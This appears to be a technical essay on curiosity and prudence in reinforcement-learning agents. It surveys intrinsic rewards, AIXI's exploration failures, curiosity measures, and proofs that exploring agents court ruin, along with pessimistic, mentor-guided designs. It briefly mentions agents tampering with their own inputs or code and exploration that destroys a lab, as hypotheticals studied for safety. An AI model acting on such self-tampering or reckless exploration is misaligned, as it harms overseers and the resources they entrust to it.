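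If curiosity is only needed for a while, designers have to decide when to remove it. If they remove the bonus while the agent still thinks the answer is worth 1, it will stop seeking answers and its estimate will stay wrong. If they wait until its estimate has reached 4, it will keep seeking answers that are worth what it gives up for them, and it will stop giving up too much for trivial ones. But the designers would also need to know that the agent's judgement was good for questions unlike any it had met, which matter most for general intelligence. Even a well-timed removal would leave the agent with only instrumental reasons to learn, and the cheesecake eater shows how such reasons can run out.

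### Experiments with extra rewards

A series of computer experiments tested whether agents can do better by their designer's standard if they also want something else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, worked with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying to collect reward. Designers usually give the agent a reward that matches their own goal. Singh and colleagues separated the two and looked for the reward function that led to the best result for the designer:

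r* = the reward function r with the highest E[F(h)]

Here h is the whole history of an agent that learns using r, F(h) is the designer's score for that history, and E is the average over many simulated lives in different environments. To find a good r, they simulated lives with each of thousands of reward functions and compared the average scores.

One experiment tested 54,000 reward functions on an agent in a small grid with two boxes. The designer scored the agent by the number of meals it ate. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In the harder version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not raise its score during that time.

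The best reward function for this version gave the agent 0.3 or 0.5 when it had just eaten and −0.05 at most other times, but only −0.01 when it was hungry and a box was half open. This small difference made the agent practise opening boxes during the half of its life without food, so it was ready when food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning then that opening boxes led to food. Some other reward functions made agents keep the boxes open even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

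Another experiment had a similar result. Water added nothing to the designer's score, but a thirsty agent could not eat. All the reward functions that did better than those based on eating alone penalized thirst. The best penalty was about 0.04, and agents with much larger penalties spent so much time avoiding thirst that they ate too little.

These results also bear on the idea of letting curiosity fade. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues discuss "shaping rewards", which speed up learning but lose their influence as the agent gains experience. They point out that a shaping reward for handling the boxes would have helped only if it had lasted long enough to maintain the habit until the food arrived.

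Another experiment tested an agent that searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it, and each time it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could plan ahead, but it planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it couldn't account for where it had already looked.

The researchers gave the agent an extra reward for taking actions it had not taken recently in the same place. The reward was proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action there. This expression is 0 after one step and 0.9 after ten. In the best reward function, this term had a weight of 0.989, and eating had a weight of 0.147.

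Over 10,000 steps, the agent with this reward function ate 408.7 worms on average, compared with 60.5 for an agent that moved at random and 1.1 for one rewarded only for eating. The last agent got stuck because it expected food where it had found some before. Since the worm kept moving, an agent had to keep exploring throughout its life.

### How much depends on the agent's limits?

The extra reward compensated for something the agent couldn't do. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this explanation by letting the agent see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. At shorter planning depths, the extra reward for novelty often helped a great deal, and in some cases it helped at least as much as two additional steps of planning. It made no difference once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, the most this small world ever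 required. An agent that couldn't plan at all moved at random with or without the extra reward.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from having goals different from its designer's. If so, curiosity for its own sake could become less useful as an agent grows more powerful. But planning eight steps ahead is enough only because the grid is tiny. A much more capable agent would still be limited relative to the real world, especially if it took on harder tasks as it improved. The experiments therefore support extra motives for any agent that is limited relative to its task, but they don't show which motives a very powerful agent would need.

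Sometimes the most useful motive was the opposite of curiosity. In another version of the grid, the agent's location sensor couldn't tell apart two positions in a dark room. An agent rewarded only for eating kept entering the room expecting to cross it, but came out on the same side. The best reward function strongly penalised visits to places the agent predicted badly, and added a small reward for actions it had rarely tried. With it, the agent took the long way round and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps instead of 14. This reward resembles prudence more than curiosity. Without the small reward for novelty, the agent would have had a reason to avoid learning, because it began with a bad model of everything.

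The same motives can work in more than one environment. Sorg and colleagues kept the reward function they had found for the dark room and moved the agent to a grid in which a giant fan blew it away from the worm. The agent ate about 78 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 81 under a reward function designed for the new grid and 34 under a reward only for eating. They call this a small and preliminary illustration, and the two environments had the same basic layout.

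Finding the right reward function for a real agent would be much harder. The researchers could simulate thousands of lives in tiny worlds, but *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that trying every candidate does not scale. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that gradually improves the reward function using the agent's experience during its life. In all these experiments, the designer's goal stayed fixed and the agents could not rewrite themselves. The results show that an extra motive can make a limited agent more successful, but not that the agent would keep the motive if it had a choice.

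### Agents that share what they learn

Even a limited agent may not need to be curious if it has many copies. In a comment on *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the writer Gwern argues that curiosity is useful only if the environment holds surprises but is not so unpredictable that learning is pointless. The agent must also be able to remember and use what it finds, and live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of finding it. If any of these conditions is missing, a system trained to maximise reward would not develop curiosity.

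Animals meet these conditions partly because they can't copy their brains. A kitten has to learn to hunt through play because nobody can transfer an adult cat's skills to it. A robot cat could start with everything earlier robot cats had learned, then adjust to its own body within seconds or minutes. Robots could also learn from simulations or from the many videos of people making mistakes.

Suppose 100 copies of an agent each choose once between A and B, and B's reward is the same for all of them. If one copy tries B first and tells the others the result, then on average it loses 1 and each of the other 99 gains 4, so the group gains 395. The experiment wouldn't be worthwhile for a single agent choosing once. The copy that tries B doesn't need to be curious, because it can try B simply by following an instruction.

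Gwern suggests an arrangement in which the copies explore efficiently as a group, although each one is the opposite of curious. Each copy receives one hypothesis about the world and acts on it without question until it succeeds or is destroyed. Likelier hypotheses go to more copies. If there were 100 copies and three hypotheses with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, about 70 copies would act on the first, 20 on the second and 10 on the third. The shared model then learns from what happened.

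The group still has to keep exploring, so pooling moves the problem from the single agent to the rule that assigns the hypotheses. If the shared model became 99.9% confident in one hypothesis, a fleet of 100 copies would test an alternative in only about one round in ten. The copies also can't test a possibility that isn't on the rule's list. Fatal mistakes are tolerable only if they destroy nothing beyond the copy that makes them. If all the copies depend on the same laboratory, one of them could destroy it for everyone.

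## Which kinds of curiosity keep an agent learning, and which run out or go astray?

The cheesecake eater stops exploring because it has tried everything that might help. An agent that values information only as a means can also stop much too soon, even if it calculates the value of information perfectly.

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers at every step. It knows that one lever always pays 0.5. It has never tried the other, which pays 0.9 every time with probability q and otherwise always pays 0. One pull reveals which. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step. If we scale the totals so that a steady income of 0.5 is worth 0.5, the agent's options are worth:

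- **Never trying the new lever:** 0.5
- **Trying it once, then keeping to the better lever:** 0.9q + (1 − q) × 0.5γ

The γ in the second line reflects the step of income that the agent loses if the new lever turns out to be bad. Trying the lever is worthwhile if:

q > 0.5(1 − γ) / (0.9 − 0.5γ)

With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 1/9, or about 0.111. If q is 0.1, trying the unknown lever is worth only 0.495, so the agent declines. It learns nothing about that lever by pulling the known one, so it faces the same choice at every step and always declines. In one case out of ten, the lever it never tries would have given 80% more reward.

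If the agent is more patient, with γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.012 and it tries the lever at once. But for any γ below 1, there is some probability so small that the agent will never try the lever. That choice is correct by the agent's own standard, but it is a problem for a designer who wants the agent to find out eventually what the lever does.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI starts with a prior, which gives a weight to each computable environment, and updates the weights as observations come in. It seeks information only as a means to reward. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, conjectured that its average performance would approach the best possible in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

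Researchers call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment μ of a given class, the following gap shrinks to zero as time goes on:

V*(μ, h) − V(μ, h)

Here h is the history so far, V is the discounted reward the agent can expect from that point on, and V* is the most any agent could expect from the same point. Both values lie between 0 and 1.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short version of Orseau's proof:

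1. Take an environment μ in which a safe action always pays 1/2. Another action starts a detour that pays nothing. The later the agent starts the detour, the longer it lasts, so that an agent starting it at step t can expect a value of at most 1/t.
2. Suppose AIXI went on taking the detour forever. An agent of this kind learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly, so its estimate of its prospects at the start of each detour would fall towards zero.
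3. But μ is deterministic and fits everything that AIXI has seen, so its weight never falls below its starting value, w(μ). Since AIXI could collect 1/2 at every step in μ by playing safe, its estimate of its prospects can never fall below w(μ)/2.
4. The estimate can't do both, so there must be a time after which AIXI never takes the detour again.
5. Now take an environment that is identical to μ until that time, but in which the detour afterwards leads to a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI never discovers the change. It goes on collecting 1/2, and the gap stays at 1/2 forever.

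Orseau named this the "good enough effect". It applies whatever weights the agent starts with, provided that every computable environment gets some weight.

Badly chosen prior weights can keep an agent from exploring at all. Leike describes a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI stick to almost any fixed way of behaving. The prior puts nearly all its weight on environments that behave normally until the agent departs from the prescribed behaviour, and then give no reward ever again. An agent that never departs from that behaviour never sees evidence against these environments. For example, if the task is to predict a string of bits and the prescribed behaviour gets every third bit right, the agent will settle for being right a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time.

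In both cases, the agent's expectations are accurate for the actions it takes but may be badly wrong about everything else. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) makes the general point that AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes but not, in general, of those it doesn't.

### Four measures of curiosity

If reasons for learning as a means can run out like this, a designer might reward the agent for learning itself. The difficulty is in defining "learning" so that the agent pursues the right thing. Researchers have proposed several definitions:

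- **Prediction error:** ‖o − ô‖², the squared distance between what the agent observes (o) and what it predicted (ô).
- **Learning progress:** L(h, old model) − L(h, new model), where L is the number of bits the agent needs to record its history h. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, calls this compression progress, because a learner that finds a pattern can store the same data in less space.
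- **Improbability of the history:** −log₂ ξ(h), where ξ(h) is the probability that the agent's hypotheses, weighted and added together, gave to the history it has observed.
- **Information gain:** Ent(w) − Ent(w′), where w and w′ are the agent's weights before and after an observation. Ent(w) = −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν), summed over every environment ν that the agent considers possible, is the entropy of the weights. It measures how uncertain the agent is about which environment it is in.

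According to *AIXIjs* (2017), one attraction of such definitions is that once designers have chosen a set of hypotheses and a prior, knowledge is an objective quantity that doesn't depend on an arbitrary reward signal.

The measures differ most in how they treat chance. Suppose an agent has two buttons. One flips a coin that the agent knows to be fair. The other lights a lamp that is either always red or always green, and the agent considers the two colours equally likely. If heads and red count as 1, and tails and green as 0, the agent's best prediction for the first press of either button is 0.5. Each press then adds the following amounts:

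| Measure | Coin, every press | Lamp, first press | Lamp, later presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Improbability of the history | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An agent that seeks prediction error or improbable histories will lose interest in a lamp after one look but keep flipping a coin forever. After 1,000 flips, its history is 1,000 bits more improbable, but it has learned nothing.

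An agent that seeks learning progress ignores coin flips because its model of them never improves. In practice, however, an agent with a large memory could memorise past flips and count the shorter description of its data as progress, unless the description's length includes the memory used to store those flips.

### How information gain leaves out noise

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. The agents in his early work looked for improbable observations. This works in a deterministic world, where only ignorance can make an outcome surprising. Leike finds that in such a world, seeking improbable histories is equivalent to seeking information gain. But noise distracts an agent that seeks improbable observations from working out which environment it is in, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*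 (2015) explains.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, solved this by building an agent that maximises expected information gain. One way to see why it works is to split up the surprise that the agent expects:

expected information gain = expected surprise − surprise that would remain if it knew the true environment

Suppose the agent isn't sure whether a coin is fair or always lands heads, and gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. It expects heads with probability 3/4, so its expected surprise is about 0.81 bits. If it knew which coin it had, it would expect 1 bit of surprise from the fair coin and none from the other, or 0.5 bits on average. The difference, 0.31 bits, is how much it expects to learn from one flip. Once the coin lands tails, the agent knows the coin is fair and has nothing left to learn from further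 flips.

The agent therefore keeps watching something that looks random as long as it gives enough weight to the possibility of a pattern, and stops once it is confident that there isn't one. A single observation can leave it more uncertain, for example by undermining a confident belief, but the gain it expects is never negative.

Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which AIXI can fail to do. They also report that it avoids actions that lead to traps. They demonstrate the agent on a small grid where one square produces random observations. Agents that seek improbable histories stay at that square, while an agent that seeks information gain explores the grid normally.

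### The noisy television

Practical learning systems can't keep a list of every computable environment, so engineers have often used prediction error, which is much easier to calculate. The best-known test of its weakness is in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), by Yuri Burda and colleagues. They trained agents in 54 environments, including many Atari video games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents often scored surprisingly well in the games, even though they never received the scores. One likely reason is that dying sends the player back to a familiar opening scene, where little can still surprise it.

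Burda and colleagues then placed a television in a maze with a reward at the end, and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. They tested two kinds of agent. One predicted features of the scene computed by a fixed, random neural network. The other predicted features it had learned by working out which action led from one scene to the next, a method that tends to filter out things the agent can't affect. It didn't filter out the television, because the agent's own action changed the picture.

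The television slowed both kinds of agent drastically, though some still learned to reach the reward reliably after much longer training. The researchers hadn't seen the problem in the video games, so they built a maze to demonstrate it.

Later methods changed what the agent has to predict. In random network distillation, which Burda and other colleagues also published in 2018, the agent predicts how a fixed, random network will respond to a picture it has already seen, rather than predicting the next picture. The network always responds to a given picture in the same way, so the agent can learn the response even if the picture itself was unpredictable. The agent soon loses interest in a television with 30 channels, but it may not lose interest in one that produces endless new pictures.

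In 2019, Deepak Pathak and colleagues instead trained several models side by side and rewarded the agent for finding situations in which their predictions disagreed. When the models have seen enough pure noise, they all settle on the same average prediction and the reward disappears. Disagreement is a rough but easy-to-compute substitute for information gain, because it rewards the agent for uncertainty that more data can remove.

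### Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq

An agent that seeks only knowledge doesn't use it for anything else. Three designs combine exploration with the pursuit of reward, and their guarantees differ in strength. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its gap from the best possible value is certain to shrink to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap, averaged over its lifetime, shrinks to zero, which allows infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. It is asymptotically optimal in mean if it may make bad mistakes, but their probability shrinks to zero.

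All three guarantees require much more than an occasional random action. Leike shows that the agent must explore again and again, each time for a whole effective horizon, the period that contains nearly all the value it cares about. With γ = 0.9, 99% of the value lies within 44 steps. If a reward appears only after an agent has chosen "down" 44 times in a row, an agent that picks "up" or "down" at random will succeed in about one attempt in 17.6 trillion. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, add that an agent whose random actions become rarer over time can miss features that appear less and less often.

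**Thompson sampling** dates from 1933 and works as follows:

1. The agent draws one environment at random, using its current weights as probabilities.
2. It acts as if that environment were certainly the true one, for a whole effective horizon.
3. It updates its weights and draws again.

In the two-lever example with q = 0.1, the agent draws "the new lever is good" about one time in ten, and when it does, it pulls that lever. The chance that it still hasn't tried the new lever after 50 draws is only about 0.5%.

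Thompson sampling corrects both optimistic and pessimistic mistakes. If the agent draws an environment that is too optimistic, it earns less than that environment predicted, and the environment loses weight. An environment that is too pessimistic may keep its weight when the agent acts on it, but it loses weight when the agent draws a better one and earns more than the pessimistic one predicted. Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that includes the true one, whatever the discounting. Cohen and colleagues describe it as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike leaves open whether it is.

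**BayesExp**, which Tor Lattimore introduced, switches between two modes:

1. The agent calculates the most information it could expect to gain over the next effective horizon.
2. If this exceeds a threshold, it pursues information alone for that whole period.
3. Otherwise it takes one step in pursuit of reward, as AIXI would.
4. It repeats the comparison with a threshold that gradually falls towards zero.

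For the untried lever with q = 0.1, the expected gain is about 0.47 bits, so BayesExp will try it once the threshold falls below that. The discount factor, which stopped the original agent from exploring, affects how long BayesExp explores but can't prevent it from exploring.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. Without a condition like this, exploration takes up too much of its life. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that becomes more far-sighted as it ages. At step 1,000, half of the value it cares about lies beyond step 2,000, so it would repeatedly have to explore for about as long as it had already lived. They prove that an agent that discounts the future this way can't be even weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments unless it makes some choices at random. Greater foresight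 made the agent with two levers more curious, but it can also make thorough exploration take too long.

**Inq**, the subject of *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, replaces the threshold with chance:

1. The agent calculates how much information it could expect to gain from exploring for various lengths of time.
2. The more it expects to gain, the more likely it is to explore.
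3. When it doesn't explore, it pursues reward.

According to Cohen and colleagues, Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its discounting is geometric (using a fixed factor like γ) or similar. This doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that no agent with a computable discount function can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. As Leike points out, their theorem covers only agents that never choose at random.

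Persistent exploration can lose an agent much of its reward. Leike compares Thompson sampling with a reward-seeking agent in a problem where one lever gives a known reward slightly below 1. Of the many other levers, one gives exactly 1 and the rest give nothing. Suppose the safe lever gives 0.999, there are 1,000 others, and each agent has 1,000 pulls. The reward-seeking agent stays with the safe lever and loses 1 in total compared with an agent that knew the best lever from the start. The Thompson sampler tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 500.

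The guarantees also don't cover how long learning takes. They concern only how well an agent does from the situation it has reached, so an agent that destroys itself by exploring still satisfies them. They also assume that the agent can't tamper with its inputs or its code. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines such tampering for several kinds of agent, including knowledge-seeking ones.

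### Has an agent that stops learning finished the job?

BayesExp and Inq explore less and less by design. If the agent's prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information. Suppose it starts with 1,024 equally likely environments, which is 10 bits of uncertainty. Its uncertainty can't fall below zero, so it can't expect to gain more than 10 bits from all its exploration. If it explores only when it expects to gain at least 0.1 bits, it should expect to explore no more than 100 times.

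Whether the assumption of finite entropy holds depends on the weights the designer chooses. Under AIXI's usual weights, which halve with each extra bit of complexity, the entropy is infinite. To make it finite, the designer has to use weights that fall faster as environments become more complex.

BayesExp's falling threshold lets it explore for smaller and smaller gains, so it can keep checking for changes at longer and longer intervals. AIXI, in Orseau's example, stops checking altogether, so only BayesExp can discover that the detour has become rewarding.

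There is a good case that curiosity has served its purpose when it fades. In this theory, an environment is a complete rule for what happens after any history, so it includes every way the world will change. An agent that has learned the rule has nothing left to discover, and further exploration would only waste time. It can still achieve many different goals, so it remains generally intelligent even though it has almost stopped learning.

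The case for information gain depends on the agent having the truth among its hypotheses. A real agent has a limited list, and it measures information gain against that list. If it gives 99.9% of its weight to one hypothesis and 0.1% to another, it has only about 0.011 bits left to gain, even if both are false. Its curiosity would fade just as it would if the agent had learned everything. Prediction error has an advantage here, because an agent whose hypotheses are all wrong will keep making errors. A designer could treat persistent errors as a warning, though noise would cause them too.

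The case also depends on unlimited computing power. A program that knows the rules of chess has no information left to gain about how the pieces move, but it may still play badly. An ideal agent could work out the best move from the rules at once, whereas a real one has to practise. Learning progress suits a real agent better than information gain, because it can reward the agent for finding a pattern in data it already has. For example, a learner that recognised a list of a million digits as digits of pi could replace about 3.3 million bits with a short program. But learning progress also falls to zero when a learner reaches the limit of its memory or its methods, so its curiosity can run out when there is plenty left to learn.

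Finally, the theory assumes that the agent has a fixed set of actions and can never lose its ability to learn. A real agent that grows more powerful can build new instruments, and each one lets it do things whose effects it has never observed. The research agent that designs battery materials might learn all it can in its present laboratory, then build a better one and find that it has much more to learn. But if it values only information gain and didn't expect to find more to learn, it may already have deleted its general learning method.

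## Why does curiosity need prudence, and what does prudence cost?

Exploring can ruin an agent by leading it into a trap, a state from which it can never recover the prospects it had before. Small risks of ruin accumulate. If each exploratory act carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 acts (0.999^1000) and about a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000.

An agent can explore forever and still have a good chance of surviving if the risks shrink fast enough. If the risk of each act, given survival so far, is p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, then:

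chance of surviving every act = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

This product stays above zero if no single act means certain ruin and the risks add up to a finite total. Suppose the first act carries a risk of 0.1% and each later act carries half the risk of the one before. The risks add up to 0.2%, and the agent has a 99.8% chance of surviving forever. If the nth act instead carries a risk of 0.1% divided by n, the risks have no finite total, so the agent is certain to be ruined eventually. But it would take more than 10^300 acts for its chance of survival to fall to 50%, so a proof of eventual ruin can matter little in practice.

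The total risk also depends on what the 0.1% stands for. An agent that faces a thousand unrelated dangers, each with a 0.1% chance of killing it, has a 37% chance of surviving them all. But if a particular kind of act is either always fatal or always safe, with a 0.1% chance that it is fatal, surviving the first attempt proves that it is safe, and the next 999 attempts add no risk. Curiosity draws an agent towards new kinds of acts, where the risks accumulate.

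An agent that cares about the future may still accept a high risk of ruin. Suppose each experiment permanently raises its income by 1% of the starting level but carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, which reduces its income to zero. After n experiments, its expected income is 0.999^n × (1 + 0.01n) times the starting level. This is highest at about 900 experiments, when a surviving agent earns ten times its starting income, but the chance of surviving that long is only 41%. An agent that maximises its expected income would accept the 59% chance of ruin, and given that goal it wouldn't be making a mistake.

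### Why trying everything ends badly

BayesExp and Inq explore less and less but never stop for good. Cohen and colleagues prove that this is dangerous for any agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Under one assumption about the true environment, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to such an agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

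An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed procedure would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. Suppose, for example, that the research agent that designs battery materials can overheat its furnace every Monday, with a 1% chance each time of burning down the laboratory. The proof works like this:

1. Suppose the agent overheats the furnace nine times and then never again.
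2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the tenth overheating, and then gives the highest possible reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment, and it fits everything the agent has seen.
3. In the second environment, the agent could get a value of 1, the maximum, by overheating the furnace on any Monday. It never does, so it always falls short of the best possible value by some margin.
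4. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same argument applies to any other finite number of attempts, so the agent must overheat the furnace infinitely often.
5. Its chance of never burning down the laboratory is at most 0.99^n after n attempts, which falls to zero.

Orseau's proof that AIXI explores too little also uses an environment that changes after the agent stops checking. Here, the possibility of such a change forces the agent to explore until something destroys it. Cohen and colleagues remark that this makes AIXI's habit of giving up on exploration look reasonable.

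The theorem's assumption, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, which would mean almost maximal reward for nearly all the time the agent cares about. An agent following such a course could safely stop exploring, because it would have nothing better to look for. Designers could try to provide a heaven by giving the agent maximum reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues point out that this would basically freeze its behaviour. They add that all the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far try everything even if a heaven exists.

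For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the result is slightly weaker. Either the event happens, or situations where the agent could cause it stop taking up a lasting share of the agent's time.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction must have lost a great deal of ordinary ability, although a chess program that can't destroy itself has lost nothing. But their definition of "incapacitated" also covers an agent with so many secure backups that nothing it did could destroy it, and few people would call that agent incapacitated. Backups are only a partial answer because the theorem covers every event, so the agent would need equally good protection against every other irreversible loss, such as the destruction of the only laboratory or the only copy of a dataset.

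### Does a sensible agent need to try everything?

One of the paper's authors introduced it in an online forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, advising that exploration isn't safe and that an agent should have a trusted person explore instead. A commenter asked why the conclusion wasn't to drop asymptotic optimality and build a Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward given its prior.

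The author replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior. A Bayes-optimal agent may balance learning and safety better, but it is not guaranteed to balance them correctly. For example, the agent that accepts a 59% chance of ruin knows the odds exactly and maximises expected income.

Another commenter objected that an agent doesn't need to prepare for every conceivable universe. He said he knows the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so he can do well without exhaustive exploration. The author answered that he is only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection limits the theorem's reach, because an agent that rules out absurd possibilities, such as a reward for the tenth furnace accident, has far fewer things to try. But the proof needs only one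 possibility that is too good to ignore and too dangerous to test, and such possibilities can arise in ordinary research even if the laws of physics stay the same.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the difficulty to a "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which before it acts. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the first action permanently determines the reward.

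A third commenter on the forum post asked for a weaker standard that would still be useful. The commenter considered comparing the agent only with strategies too simple to contain the best answer, but couldn't find a suitable class. Even the class of fast programs includes one that picks the best answer by luck. The author's only suggestion was to require the agent to do as well as a mentor.

### Three formal versions of prudence

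**Risk aversion** is the simplest way to make an agent more careful. The designer applies a function u to the agent's income, chosen so that each extra unit adds less than the one before (in calculus, u″ < 0). The agent then maximises the average of u. In the example with the experiments, different functions give very different results:

| What the agent maximises | Experiments | Chance of survival | Expected income |
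|---|---|---|---|
| Income | About 900 | 41% | 4.1 |
| Square root of income | About 400 | 67% | 3.4 |
| Logarithm of income | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Income, with total risk capped at 1% | 10 | 99% | 1.1 |

The square-root agent still accepts a one-in-three chance of ruin. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the logarithmic agent refuses any chance of ruin. If every action carried some chance of ruin, it would rate all its options as infinitely bad and have no basis for choosing between them. The cap is closest to what most people mean by prudence, but it works only if the agent knows the risk of each experiment.

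**Precaution** is how an agent prepares for a risk it can't avoid. Under the standard definition, which the economist Miles Kimball gave in 1990, an agent is prudent if the third derivative of its utility function u is positive (u‴ > 0). The ratio −u‴/u″ measures the strength of its prudence. This means that the value of one more unit falls at a slowing rate as the agent gets richer, so a loss raises that value more than an equal gain lowers it.

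Suppose the research agent has 100 hours of computing time this week, some of which it can save, and will get either 50 or 150 next week with equal probability. Let u be the logarithm of the hours it uses in a week. An extra hour adds about 1/100 to u if the agent has 100 hours, 1/50 if it has 50, and 1/150 if it has 150. The agent does best by saving about 11 hours. If it were certain to get 100 next week, it would save nothing. An agent with a quadratic u also dislikes risk, but it would save nothing in either case because the third derivative of its u is zero.

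Precaution in this sense gives an agent a reason to hold spare resources and perhaps spare skills. It doesn't help the agent decide which experiments to avoid, and like risk aversion, it takes the probabilities as given.

**Pessimism** is for an agent that doesn't know how dangerous the world is. The agent keeps a set of worlds it still finds plausible and judges each plan by how well it would do in the worst of them.

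### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent of this kind. It can call on a mentor, which may be a human or a program that designers already trust, to choose an action on its behalf. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the world by how probable they are, and takes models from the top of the list until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share, β (beta).
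2. For every possible policy, it calculates the expected reward in the worst of those models. It picks the policy for which this worst-case figure is highest.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, using its current weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
4. If the mentor's figure beats its own worst-case figure by more than a randomly drawn margin, it lets the mentor act. It also does so if every policy has a worst-case figure of zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

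The choice of β matters a great deal. Suppose the research agent has a familiar method that always yields 0.5, and a new one whose effects it is unsure of:

| Possible world | Weight | Familiar method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new method works very well | 90% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The new method works slightly better | 8% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The new method ruins the agent | 2% | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that goes by averages would expect about 0.86 from the new method and use it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two worlds, in which the new method yields at least 0.6, so it would also use the new method. With β = 0.99, it considers all three worlds, and the worst case is 0, so it keeps to the familiar method unless the mentor takes over.

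Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that a program can recognise within certain limits of time and memory, they show that:

chance that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the weight that the agent initially gives to a "twin" of the true world, which behaves identically until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two. As long as the twin is among the models the agent considers, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. The furnace argument applies here in reverse, since a pessimistic agent has to avoid an imagined disaster, whereas an agent that must do well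 in every environment has to pursue an imagined reward.

The designers don't have to describe or even think of the event, which is useful when nobody can list everything that might go wrong. But the guarantee requires a β very close to 1. If w is 0.001, then β = 0.999 guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a long time, so that the true world and its twin both gain weight.

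The agent can still outdo its mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever β is. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that people often miss patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real, and that a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to exploit those patterns.

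Pessimism doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, which is a drawback for an agent that should stay generally intelligent. The first battery made from a new material is as unprecedented as the first explosion in the laboratory, and the twin worlds count equally against both. The mentor can set a precedent by doing something first, but pessimism then no longer gives this protection against it. If β is high enough, the agent won't do anything that neither it nor the mentor has done before. The agent is also intractable except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

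### Mentee, an agent that lets someone else explore

Cohen and colleagues offer a different design, called Mentee. It keeps the curiosity of Inq but hands the exploring to a mentor. It works as follows:

1. Mentee starts with a prior over all computable environments and another over the policies that the mentor might be following. Both have finite entropy.
2. For periods of various lengths, it calculates how much information it could expect to gain, about the world and about the mentor, by letting the mentor act for the whole period.
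3. It turns these figures into a probability of deferring. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. One-step periods can contribute at most 1/2 to this probability, two-step periods 1/6, three-step periods 1/12 and so on, so that the total never exceeds 1.
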